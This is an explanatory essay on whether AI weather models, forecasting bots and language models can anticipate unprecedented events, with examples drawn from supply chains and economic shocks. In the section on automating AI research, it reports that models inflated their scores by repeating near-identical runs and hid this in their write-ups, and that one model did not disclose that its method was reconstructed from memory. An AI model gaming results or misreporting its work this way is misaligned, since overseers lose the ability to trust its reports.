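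If the local record is 38, a model that outputs the mean will never forecast a record on days like this, even if it has the odds exactly right. This shrinkage towards the mean gets stronger with lead time because the possible outcomes spread out. FuXi is an extreme example. In a later analysis of 2020 on a coarser grid, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,096 cases in which FuXi forecast record wind two days ahead, but only 38 ten days ahead. The counts for HRES were 4,438 and 4,681.

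HRES forecasts don't shrink in this way because each one is a single simulation of how the weather might develop. Over 100 days like the one in the example, HRES might forecast 40 degrees about ten times, which is the right number of records. So shrinkage can explain why the AI models forecast too few records.

It does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. If the simulation's ten hot forecasts fall on random days, it will forecast 30 on nine out of ten of the days that reach 40. Its average shortfall on those days is 9 degrees, the same as for a constant forecast of 31, and its typical error is slightly larger. To do better, HRES must predict to some extent which days will be hot, run hotter in general, or benefit from the way the forecasts are scored.

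### Choosing cases by their outcome

Scoring forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If one day in ten reaches 40 degrees and the rest reach 30, someone who forecasts 40 every day will be wrong by 10 degrees on nine days out of ten, but will get a perfect score when only the 40-degree days are counted.

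The same selection can produce errors that grow with the margin of the record, as Van Velthoven and colleagues prove for an ideal forecast of the mean. The mean takes lower outcomes into account too, so when only outcomes above some threshold are kept, their average is higher than the forecast. Raising the threshold raises that average or leaves it the same, while the forecast doesn't change. Even a perfect forecast of the mean can therefore show a growing shortfall, so the shortfall isn't by itself evidence of a cap.

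Zhang and colleagues took several steps to address the dilemma. They reported errors over the whole year as well as errors on records. They counted both false alarms and missed records, and HRES did better on the trade-off between the two. They also selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, keeping only those in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

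These checks address how cases were selected, but not which data counts as the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed the field's custom of scoring AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0, the starting states of HRES's own forecasts. For the operational AI models, they used HRES-fc0 throughout. The two datasets differ in resolution and in the version of the physical model behind them, and an event that breaks a record in one often does not in the other.

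When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every model against the same data, whether the AI models beat HRES on temperature depended on the dataset. For heat records in 2020, two days ahead, GraphCast's typical error was 1.42 degrees against ERA5, compared with 2.27 for HRES. Against HRES-fc0, GraphCast's error on the same events was 1.40 degrees, compared with 0.87 for HRES. The other two AI models showed the same reversal, which remained when the researchers selected cases by the forecast. For wind, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records with either dataset, so the AI models' weakness there is better established.

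Shrinkage and selection cannot explain why, in the cyclone experiment, only the copies of FourCastNet trained without strong storms failed so badly. All 25 copies had the same design and training method, and Sun and colleagues scored them on the same storms with the same data, so both effects would affect every copy.

### Forecasting probabilities

One way to avoid the dispute is to compare probability forecasts from both kinds of model. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts for the same moment, and the share of its members that exceed the record is used as the probability of a record. Wessel and colleagues compared the 50-member IFS ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google: WeatherGen (the operational form of a model called GenCast), with 56 members, and WeatherNext 2, with 64. They used forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made from 12 hours to five days ahead, and again defined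 records relative to 1979–2017.

The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. The score is averaged over every day, so a forecaster who always predicts a record scores badly.

Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average Brier score for records was 24% lower than that of the IFS ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. The AI ensembles were also better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were closer to how often records fell. For every 100 records that each ensemble's probabilities implied, about 97 occurred for WeatherNext 2 and about 95 for WeatherGen, compared with 148 for the IFS.

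Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on July 19, 2022, the temperature was above every IFS member even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

Wessel and colleagues corrected much of the IFS's problem with a standard statistical adjustment, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of records that exceeded every ensemble member fell to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. But the adjusted ensemble forecast too many records, and only 72 occurred for every 100 its forecasts implied. The share of missed records is calculated only on days when a record fell, so forecasting too many records can lower it. The Brier score, which penalizes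 such overforecasting, improved by 14% but was still much worse than the AI models' scores.

In the same study, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the IFS ensemble average on more than 80% of the records, whereas a simulation whose hot days fell at random would do so about half the time. A likely reason is that in 2022 both HRES and HRES-fc0, the data used to score the forecasts, had a higher resolution than the ensemble.

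The AI models' results also depend on which dataset is used to score the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used HRES-fc0, which Google had also used to fine-tune both AI models. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

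Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with temperatures measured at 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the IFS's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. The longer lead time falls in daytime over most land, when the AI models had a larger advantage. The station comparison is the fairest, although both reference datasets draw on the same stations. The AI models look worse in it than in the other comparisons, as 50–52% of station records were above every AI ensemble member, though the share was higher for the IFS, at 62–63%.

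### Were the 2022 records new to the models?

Weather that breaks a 1979–2017 record is not necessarily new to a model with more recent training data. Each year's operational GenCast forecasts come from a version fine-tuned on data up to the start of that year, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced WeatherNext 2. For 2022, that means data through 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 also came from a version trained through 2021. So neither model had trained on 2022, but both had trained on data from 2018 to 2021, which the definition of a record excludes. For example, if a town's hottest July day was 36 degrees up to 2017, then 39 in 2019, a July day of 38 in 2022 would count as a record even though the models had trained on a hotter one in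 the same place.

The 2020 study has a similar flaw. GraphCast's forecasts for that year came from a version trained through 2019, but the operational version had been fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. This version still performed worse than HRES on that year's records, so novelty cannot fully explain its errors.

Van Velthoven and colleagues closed this gap by defining the records of 2022 against 1979–2021, which covers the training years of all four AI ensembles they tested. These included WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast. The researchers scored how well each ensemble forecast both the chance of breaking the record and the margin. Measured against ERA5, all four beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold at every lead time. Two days ahead, their scores were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, they were 2–10% better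 for heat and 9–17% better for cold. For wind, three of the models were 16–19% better at two days, but the small GenCast was 29% worse.

The AI models' advantage on heat therefore doesn't depend on the missing four years. However, almost all of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead (about 99%) came from days when no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that didn't happen. On days when records did fall, it was hardly better than the IFS. Fewer false alarms are useful, since people stop heeding warnings that prove wrong, but they don't help a city prepare for a heatwave that does arrive. The other three models improved on the IFS on both kinds of day.

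The choice of data also matters here. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the forecasts against HRES-fc0, the three models trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than the IFS at forecasting heat just beyond the record. They did better further beyond it, but the evidence is limited because only 28 cases in ERA5 exceeded the heat record by more than two standard deviations of local variability, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.

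As with the Dubai storm, these models may have learned from similar events elsewhere. Forty degrees was unprecedented in Britain in July 2022 but is common in hotter countries, so the heat studies mostly test translocation, the ability to apply patterns learned in one region to another. In the cyclone experiment, by contrast, the training data contained no storms of the required strength anywhere in the tropics. The two sets of results are compatible, and Wessel and colleagues say that theirs do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

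### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Despite FourCastNet's failure, the best AI model now leads the field in hurricane forecasting. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6, 2026. The model also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

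Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, in early October, is a recent example. Conventional models at first forecast that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

Track forecasts like this are weak evidence of how well a model handles unprecedented storms, because even the FourCastNet networks with no strong storms in their training data got the tracks about right. Intensity is harder to predict, and AI models differ widely in how well they do it. The AI version of the ECMWF's model beat the conventional one on tracks in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

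DeepMind's model did much better in 2025, when it helped the National Hurricane Center predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before the storm hit Jamaica. The center's verification report for that season found it the best individual model for both track and intensity, according to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center*. This shows that AI models can forecast very strong hurricanes. But DeepMind's model, like the FourCastNet copies trained on the full dataset, learned from decades of global data that contain many strong cyclones. Its record therefore doesn't show how it would handle a storm stronger than any it was trained on. Testing this would require repeating the deletion experiment with a model of this kind, or using simulated storms, which could also serve as extra training data.

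### What is settled, and what carries over to economies

AI models can forecast heat that exceeds local records. AI ensembles forecast record heat at least as well as the leading physics ensemble of 2022, and station measurements suggest they do better. This evidence comes from a single year, and the ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble.

The only controlled experiment on cyclones stronger than any in the training data tested one older model, which clearly failed. Even less is known about how well AI models forecast record-breaking rain. Zhang and colleagues excluded rain from their study because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases, and Wessel and colleagues warn that extreme rain may be too rare for this kind of statistical comparison. GraphCast did forecast the 2024 Dubai rain well, but that is only one storm, and similar ones had occurred elsewhere.

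The good results on heat give little reason for optimism about economic shocks. A weather model can learn about 40°C heat in London from hotter places, but in the spring of 2020 a retailer had few earlier lockdowns to learn from, because most countries closed their shops within weeks of one another. Publishing a weather forecast doesn't change the relation between pressure and wind, but publishing a forecast of shortages can cause them by prompting people to stock up. Economists also lack a model like the IFS, whose equations are reliable enough to show whether a missed event was predictable. A single year of weather provides hundreds of thousands of record cases, though many belong to the same events, while a bank may have data on only two or three financial crises.

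The statistical problems do apply to forecasts in other fields, because they depend on arithmetic rather than physics. If demand is likely to be 30 units but has a one-in-ten chance of being 40, a sales model trained on squared error will forecast the average, 31, and a shop that stocks 31 will run out whenever demand reaches 40. A manager who reviews forecasts only after a shortage will favour a model that always predicts high demand. Good accuracy in normal months does not show that a sales model can forecast an exceptional one, just as good accuracy in ordinary weather did not show that FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms could forecast them.

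## Language models and events after their training data

A language model's training text stops at a date called the knowledge cut-off. Later events are missing from it, much as the strongest storms were missing from some of FourCastNet's training data, but the model can still read about them in its input. On the first day of the lockdown, the shop's demand model forecast 50 units as usual because its only input was the price. A language model that receives that morning's newspaper along with the price has the lockdown in its input, without anyone having to foresee the event and add a column for it.

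The model may also be able to compare the event with earlier ones. The shop's records contain no lockdown, but the text that language models train on includes accounts of past epidemics, wartime rationing and people emptying supermarkets before hurricanes. From these a model can infer, probably correctly, that demand for household goods will rise. It is harder to infer how much demand will rise and for how long, which the shop needs to know to decide how much to order. People stock up for a hurricane over a few days and then stop, while a lockdown can last for months.

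### New facts and new structures

A new fact fits relations the model has already learned. If a central bank raises its interest rate after the cut-off, a model that finds the announcement can reason about mortgages much as it would after any earlier rise. A new structure is a change in the relations themselves, which an earlier section called concept shift. A search engine can find the date shops must close, but on that date no document yet describes the new relation between price and demand.

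The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 involved both missing facts and outdated knowledge. A model could have learned through search that depositors were leaving, but it would still have had to judge how quickly the bank might fail. Most of what it had learned about bank runs came from before online banking changed how they unfold, and getting the news faster would not have corrected that.

Language models can handle an unprecedented situation more easily once people have written about it. Within weeks of the first COVID-19 lockdowns, reporters were describing which goods had run out, and a model with a search engine could have found this information even though it could not have inferred it. Updating a model's weights to include new information takes longer than making it available through search. Language models should therefore be least reliable in the first hours or days of an event,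 and wherever the people who can see what is happening don't publish it.

### From a news report to a probability

Most of the evidence on how well language models anticipate real events comes from forecasting bots, programs that combine a model with instructions and search tools. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, operates 65 simple bots of its own. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes how they typically work. Each bot searches for news and passes a summary to a language model with a prompt of about 30 lines. The model writes how much time is left until the outcome is known, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each answer, then gives a probability. The bot does this five times and combines the results.

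Suppose a forecasting bot is asked whether a port closed by a cyberattack on March 3 will reopen by April 2. The bot must first establish what counts as reopening, which could be one berth in use or a return to normal traffic. Bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey named misreading a question's criteria as a cause of catastrophic misses.

Next the model has to find out what is happening. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents still can't read some web pages that people can, particularly those that rely on JavaScript. The port's status page may be one of them. Early in a crisis, there may be no status page, or the first reports may be wrong.

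The bot then looks for similar cases. Suppose it finds 20 earlier port closures, 18 of which ended within 30 days. That suggests a probability of 90%. But only two of the 20 followed cyberattacks, and one of those ended within 30 days, which suggests 50%, though on almost no evidence. A bot that gives the two figures equal weight will answer 70%. This is the difficulty Knight described for the manufacturer, and more searching won't remove it if there are no more cases to find.

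De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, considers this kind of research the bots' main advantage over people. In half an hour, a language model can do research and analysis that would take de Neufville a week, and it can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical frequencies. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. The advantage should be greatest when relevant cases exist but are tedious to collect. Its value is much less clear when there are none. De Neufville also says that the agents are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters make.

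The Metaculus prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice on average, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 contest resolved to No, but it moves the forecast in the wrong direction when an event breaks with the past.

Combining several runs does little to solve these problems. If five runs on the port question return 88%, 90%, 90%, 91% and 92%, the median is 90%, but the spread may be narrow only because every run used the same 20 closures. The AI weather models had a similar problem, since they made errors on the same events.

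### Results from forecasting contests

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots and has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. On August 20, the bot laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of a human forecaster with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September. None had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville compares such contests to exhibition matches, which show that bots are good but not that they are as good as the best people.

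Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answer the same questions as the bots. There were 99 shared questions in spring 2026. Metaculus picks a team of ten bots by ranking all the bots on other questions, so luck on the shared ones can't influence the choice. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing the professionals' forecasts. The bots therefore had slightly fresher news, which might matter for a fast-moving event.

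For each question, the bots' head-to-head score is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each season's average score into probabilities, for a case in which the professionals gave a 50% probability to the outcome that occurred.

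| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The improvement since 2025 is large. But individual professionals still do well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

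### How many of the questions were about something new?

Probably few of the spring questions were about unprecedented events. The typical ones Wilson lists include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, whether OpenAI would file to list its shares, and what gasoline would cost in April. Tesla's deliveries and gasoline prices have long histories. OpenAI had never filed for a listing, but many other companies had. Wilson breaks down the spring results by question form (yes-or-no, numeric or multiple choice), and this breakdown doesn't show how the bots did on the least familiar questions.

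The question format excludes black swans in Barth and Schreft's sense, because someone has to write each question before the event happens. Such events can only affect the answers to questions about other things, as when an unforeseen war changes the price of gasoline.

Contests are also a weak test of forecasts for unlikely events, even when somebody thought to ask about them. Suppose 20 of the 99 questions concern unlikely shocks, each with a true probability of 5%. The professionals correctly forecast 5% every time, and the bots forecast 1%. For each shock that doesn't happen, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.99/0.95), or about 4 points, on the professionals. For each one that does, they lose 161. If the shocks are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 happens. In that case, the bots' overconfidence gains them about 82 points, or 0.8 points per question over the season. With one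 shock, they lose about 83 points. Either result is larger than the gap between the teams in summer 2026, so a near tie over one season is compatible with the bots being noticeably worse or noticeably better than the professionals at judging rare events.

A Metaculus rule further weakens the evidence on extremes. The site rejects numeric forecasts that put little or no probability on the range the question allows, so bots aren't penalized for their very worst numeric forecasts. People can't submit such forecasts through the site's interface either. The rule is meant to prevent astronomically bad scores, which is reasonable for a contest, but it removes some of the errors that matter most to anyone planning for a shock.

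### Forecasts that lean on market prices

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on ForecastBench, another benchmark that compares AI with people (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price with each of these. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how many forecasters improved on that price. As of August 11, 442 of those with enough resolved questions had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. The median superforecaster and one AI system came close, but a program that copied the price would have done about as well on these questions.

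Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that anchors its forecasts to market prices will change them whenever the market moves. It describes a case in which superforecasters barely changed their forecasts about the Federal Reserve, because the Fed itself had signalled nothing, and were right. One case can't show which approach is better in general, and Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. The reply also cites the large leads that professionals once had on Metaculus, which have since disappeared. The objection still matters for new events, because a market price reflects the judgement of people who have already reacted to the news. A bot that does well with a price may do much worse on a question with no market, such as whether a particular supplier will resume shipments.

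In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, and asks how quickly that success declines on other types. One of these is the conditional question, about how one event would change the chance of another. Much planning for unprecedented events involves such questions, such as how likely a recession would be if an earthquake closed the main factories that make advanced chips. An ordinary forecasting contest can score the answer only if the earthquake happens, which would take a century on average if the chance were 1% each year.

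### Outcomes that leak into backtests

Questions about future events take weeks or months to resolve, so researchers would like to run backtests, which apply a forecasting method to past data. This is difficult with language models because their training data may include what happened. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model trained on text up to 2024 could have foreseen the economic effects of COVID-19, and gives it only news from before February 2020. The model has still been trained on four years of writing about the pandemic. The researcher can tell it to ignore that writing but has no way to check whether it did.

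Even partial leakage can change a result substantially. Suppose a model's average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.20 on questions whose answers it can't know, and in a backtest it recalls the outcomes of three questions in ten. If it scores 0 on those and averages 0.20 on the rest, its overall average is 0.14, and it appears 30% better than it is.

Leakage is probably worse for shocks than for routine events. People write far more about a pandemic or a bank failure than about an ordinary quarter, so a model is more likely to recall how the shock turned out. If so, backtests exaggerate a model's skill most for the events that are hardest to forecast. A live contest avoids this problem because the model makes its forecasts before the outcomes are known.

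FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting tools, checked one of its own backtests for signs that a model was recalling outcomes. Most of the wins it examined for Claude Opus 5 were correct "no" answers to questions about whether something would happen by a deadline. A sample of the model's search queries contained no terms that became relevant only after the question's date. Both findings suggest that the model was doing research instead. But correctly doubting that something will happen by a deadline is a different skill from recognising the rare occasion when something drastic will happen.

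FutureSearch could not rule out that Claude Opus 5 benefited from training data that ended closer to the dates of the questions. Even without knowing any outcomes, the model knew more about the news of spring 2026 and could search more precisely. The training cut-offs of the models compared ranged from June 2025 to May 2026. Part of a newer model's lead may therefore come from more recent data, and that part will shrink as the data ages.

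### Unfamiliar problems in mathematics and research

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether language models can reason beyond familiar patterns at all. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial letter puzzles and found that their step-by-step reasoning broke down on puzzles unlike those in training. Training from scratch gave the researchers full control over what was new to the models, which nobody has with a commercial model. The study did not establish whether much larger models, trained on far more varied text, have the same limit.

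Later results in mathematics, none of which appeared in any training text, show that the finding doesn't carry over in any simple way. In June 2026 the best model solved six of the ten previously unseen problems in a test called First Proof, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two further advances: AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean.

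Mathematics is a favourable setting, however, because the statement of a problem contains everything that defines it, the rules stay the same while the model works, and a proof checker rejects every wrong proof. A model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes, whereas nobody can check a forecast about the second week of a new crisis until that week is over.

Machine-learning research lies in between, because experiments give feedback, but it is noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two models try to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has an AI model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors and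 no internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure adjusted for time was 15%. The method seems to have come from older ones that the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, a tactic that would have been useless with a proof checker but here let random variation raise their best scores. Their transcripts show that they recognised this effect, but in their write-ups they hid it or barely mentioned it.

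The training data of two newer models probably included the SDPO paper, and their results show how leakage affects such a test. One of the models, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Someone who saw only the score and the write-up could have thought the model invented the method. Even the newer models fell short of the human result, so the test partly measures how well models carry out an idea, as well as how they cope with novelty. It also covers only one task. *InnovatorBench*, which tested earlier models such as GPT-5 on research tasks, listed "overreliance on template-based reasoning", impatience and poor management of resources among their failings.

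### Easy questions with a changed detail

A language model can also make mistakes when a situation closely resembles a familiar one. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, written in 136 groups of four close variants. They kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. They got all 16 answers right (four tries at each of the four variants) in an average of 86% of the groups.

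If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, so repeating them would never reveal the mistake.

Most of the errors have little to do with novelty, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. In another 8%, the model answered the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. An AI judge assigned these labels, so the shares are approximate. In that 8%, the model made the same kind of error as applying the course of older bank runs to Silicon Valley Bank, except that the question included the changed detail. Such errors made up under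 1% of all the answers in the test, and people make them too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

There is some evidence that the newest models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar situation by practising in it. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This improvement depends on being able to start again, whereas a retailer in its first lockdown has to place orders without having been through one before.

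## Demand forecasts and supply chains under shocks

To decide how much to order, most retailers first use a model to estimate next week's demand from past sales. The model's past errors indicate how far actual demand might stray from the estimate, and the retailer adds extra units, known as safety stock, to cover most of that range. It then subtracts the goods it already has or is waiting for, and orders the rest. The supplier treats these orders as its own demand and goes through the same steps, so a forecasting error in one shop can affect firms that never deal with the shop's customers.

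### How much stock a forecast justifies

Suppose weekly demand for toilet paper at a store averages 100 packs, with a standard deviation of 20, and follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. To have enough in 95% of weeks, the store needs a stock 1.645 standard deviations above the average:

stock = 100 + 1.645 × 20 ≈ 133 packs

The 33 packs above the average are the safety stock. If people start stocking up and demand reaches 200, the store sells 133 packs and leaves 67 orders unmet.

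A more cautious target would not have helped much. Covering 99.9% of weeks takes about 162 packs, still 38 too few. Under the normal distribution, weekly demand of 200 should occur about once in 67,000 years. That estimate is so far off because the standard deviation was calculated only from weeks without panic buying.

The sales record then understates the shock. The store sold 133 packs, but unless someone counts the customers who left without any, a model trained on sales will treat 133 as that week's demand and keep ordering too little, even after it has the new data.

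### How orders grow along the chain

Firms can also order too much. For example, a store, a wholesaler and a factory might each want two weeks of expected sales in stock or on order, and each expect next week's demand to equal this week's. Suppose customers who have been buying 100 packs a week start buying 110. The store now wants 220 packs instead of 200, so it orders 110 to replace what it sold and another 20 to raise its stock. The wholesaler receives the order for 130 and applies the same rule.

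| Week | Customers buy | Store orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |

A 10% rise in purchases nearly quadruples the factory's output and then stops it, because the rule gives −170 packs for week 3. This growth in order swings from one firm to the next is called the bullwhip effect. It also distorts the factory's records, which show demand collapsing in week 3 even though customers are buying more than they did in week 1. A model trained on those records will learn from the distortion.

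*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) lists causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than customer demand, that operations researchers identified in the 1990s. They include treating a change in orders as a change in demand, as in the table, ordering in large batches, and reacting to price changes. Rationing is another cause, because when a supplier can fill only half of each order, a store that needs 100 packs has a reason to ask for 200.

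People's ordering decisions also make the bullwhip effect worse. In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise, players run the firms in a supply chain and decide each week how much to order. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Croson and Donohue removed all four causes and told every player the distribution of customer demand. The bullwhip effect remained, partly because players did not fully account for the goods they had ordered but not yet received.

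### Retail models in the pandemic

*Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (Heaven, MIT Technology Review, May 2020) reports that at the end of February, COVID-19 products filled Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries in less than a week, displacing phone cases and Lego. At an Indian company that supplied sauces to retailers, bulk orders broke the predictions of an automated inventory system, which had never trained on a spike that large.

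Some relationships between variables changed, as well as the quantities. According to an advertising consultant whom Heaven interviewed, the promised delivery time became one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked an ad would buy the product. Fast delivery had previously been a given, so a model could have learned little from older data about how customers react to a long wait.

Featurespace, which detects credit card fraud, had much less trouble. Its models look for unusual spending, such as expensive items and purchases in new places, and people were buying fewer expensive items and shopping in fewer new places. They mostly kept to some of their old spending habits, so most of their spending stayed within the range of the training data. Engineers stepped in only when purchases of garden equipment and power tools surged. How much people's lives changed was therefore a poor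 guide to how badly a given model would do. These accounts are anecdotes, though, and the one about the sauce company comes from a consultancy that the company had asked for help.

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether each item will be on the shelf when a worker arrives to collect a customer's order. Based on an interview with the company's machine-learning director, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that an accuracy metric fell from 93% to 61% after mid-March. By June it had recovered to about 85%. Instacart had begun training on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updating its predictions every hour instead of every three.

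It is unclear what the percentages measure, because Vanian describes the metric once as how many items workers find in a store and once as how often the model is correct. If it is the share of ordered items that workers found, part of the drop reflects empty shelves and part of the recovery reflects restocking. Instacart's later account does not repeat the figures but confirms that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened.

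Instacart also describes a remedy that needs no retraining, which is to adjust how high an item's predicted chance of being found must be before customers see it. For example, if every prediction becomes 20 percentage points too high, raising the threshold from 70% to 90% ensures that items shown still have a real chance above 70%, though customers see fewer of them. Instacart can make this change immediately, but it works only while the model still ranks items roughly correctly. In March 2020, toilet paper went from being one of the items most likely to be in stock to one of the scarcest, and raising a single threshold would have hidden many available goods before it hid the toilet paper. Instacart therefore built in separate thresholds for different retailers, places and categories.

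### Tariffs that firms could see coming

The US tariffs of 2025 differed from the pandemic in that the government announced the rates. The additional tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145% in April and fell to 30% in May. A company could calculate the new cost of an import exactly, but to forecast sales at the resulting price, it often had to extrapolate beyond the prices it had charged before.

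An announced tariff also changes when firms buy. An importer that sells 100 units a week and learns that a tariff will start in eight weeks could order 200 units a week until then and nothing for the following eight weeks. Its customers buy the same amount throughout, but its supplier sees orders double and then stop. A model that relies on the supplier's recent orders will forecast too much demand for the first weeks of the tariff.

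To predict the eight weeks when orders double, the supplier's model would need the announced future tariff rate and past examples of importers preparing for a tariff. The current rate would not be enough, because it stays the same during those weeks. Even with the added data, the forecast could still be wrong, because importers who expect a government to reverse its decision within weeks may wait instead of buying early.

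### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

War between the United States and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping in early 2026. About 20 million barrels of oil a day, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, had passed through it in 2025 (Occhino, 2026, *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon*). Traders warned of oil at $200 a barrel, and the United Nations said 45 million people might starve.

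In *The Cathedral, The Bazaar And The Hormuz Catastrophe That Never Came*, an opinion piece for the shipping site gCaptain, Konrad (2026) asks why the Hormuz crisis didn't do more damage. Brent crude, the international benchmark, passed $120 but had fallen a fifth from its peak by late May, and American shops stayed full. Konrad suggests that AI had finally made trade more efficient and that the war absorbed the gains, so they never reached consumers as lower prices. Konrad presents this as a possibility, but treats the absence of a catastrophe as proof of it.

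The absence of a catastrophe is equally good evidence for several other possible causes, all of which can be explained without AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations* (2026) notes that before the war, forecasters expected a surplus of nearly four million barrels a day for the year. Advanced economies released about 273 million barrels from strategic stocks, equal to two weeks of normal traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent millions of barrels a day through pipelines that bypass the strait. China, which had built up record reserves, cut its seaborne imports by more than five million barrels a day, a quarter of what used to pass through the strait.

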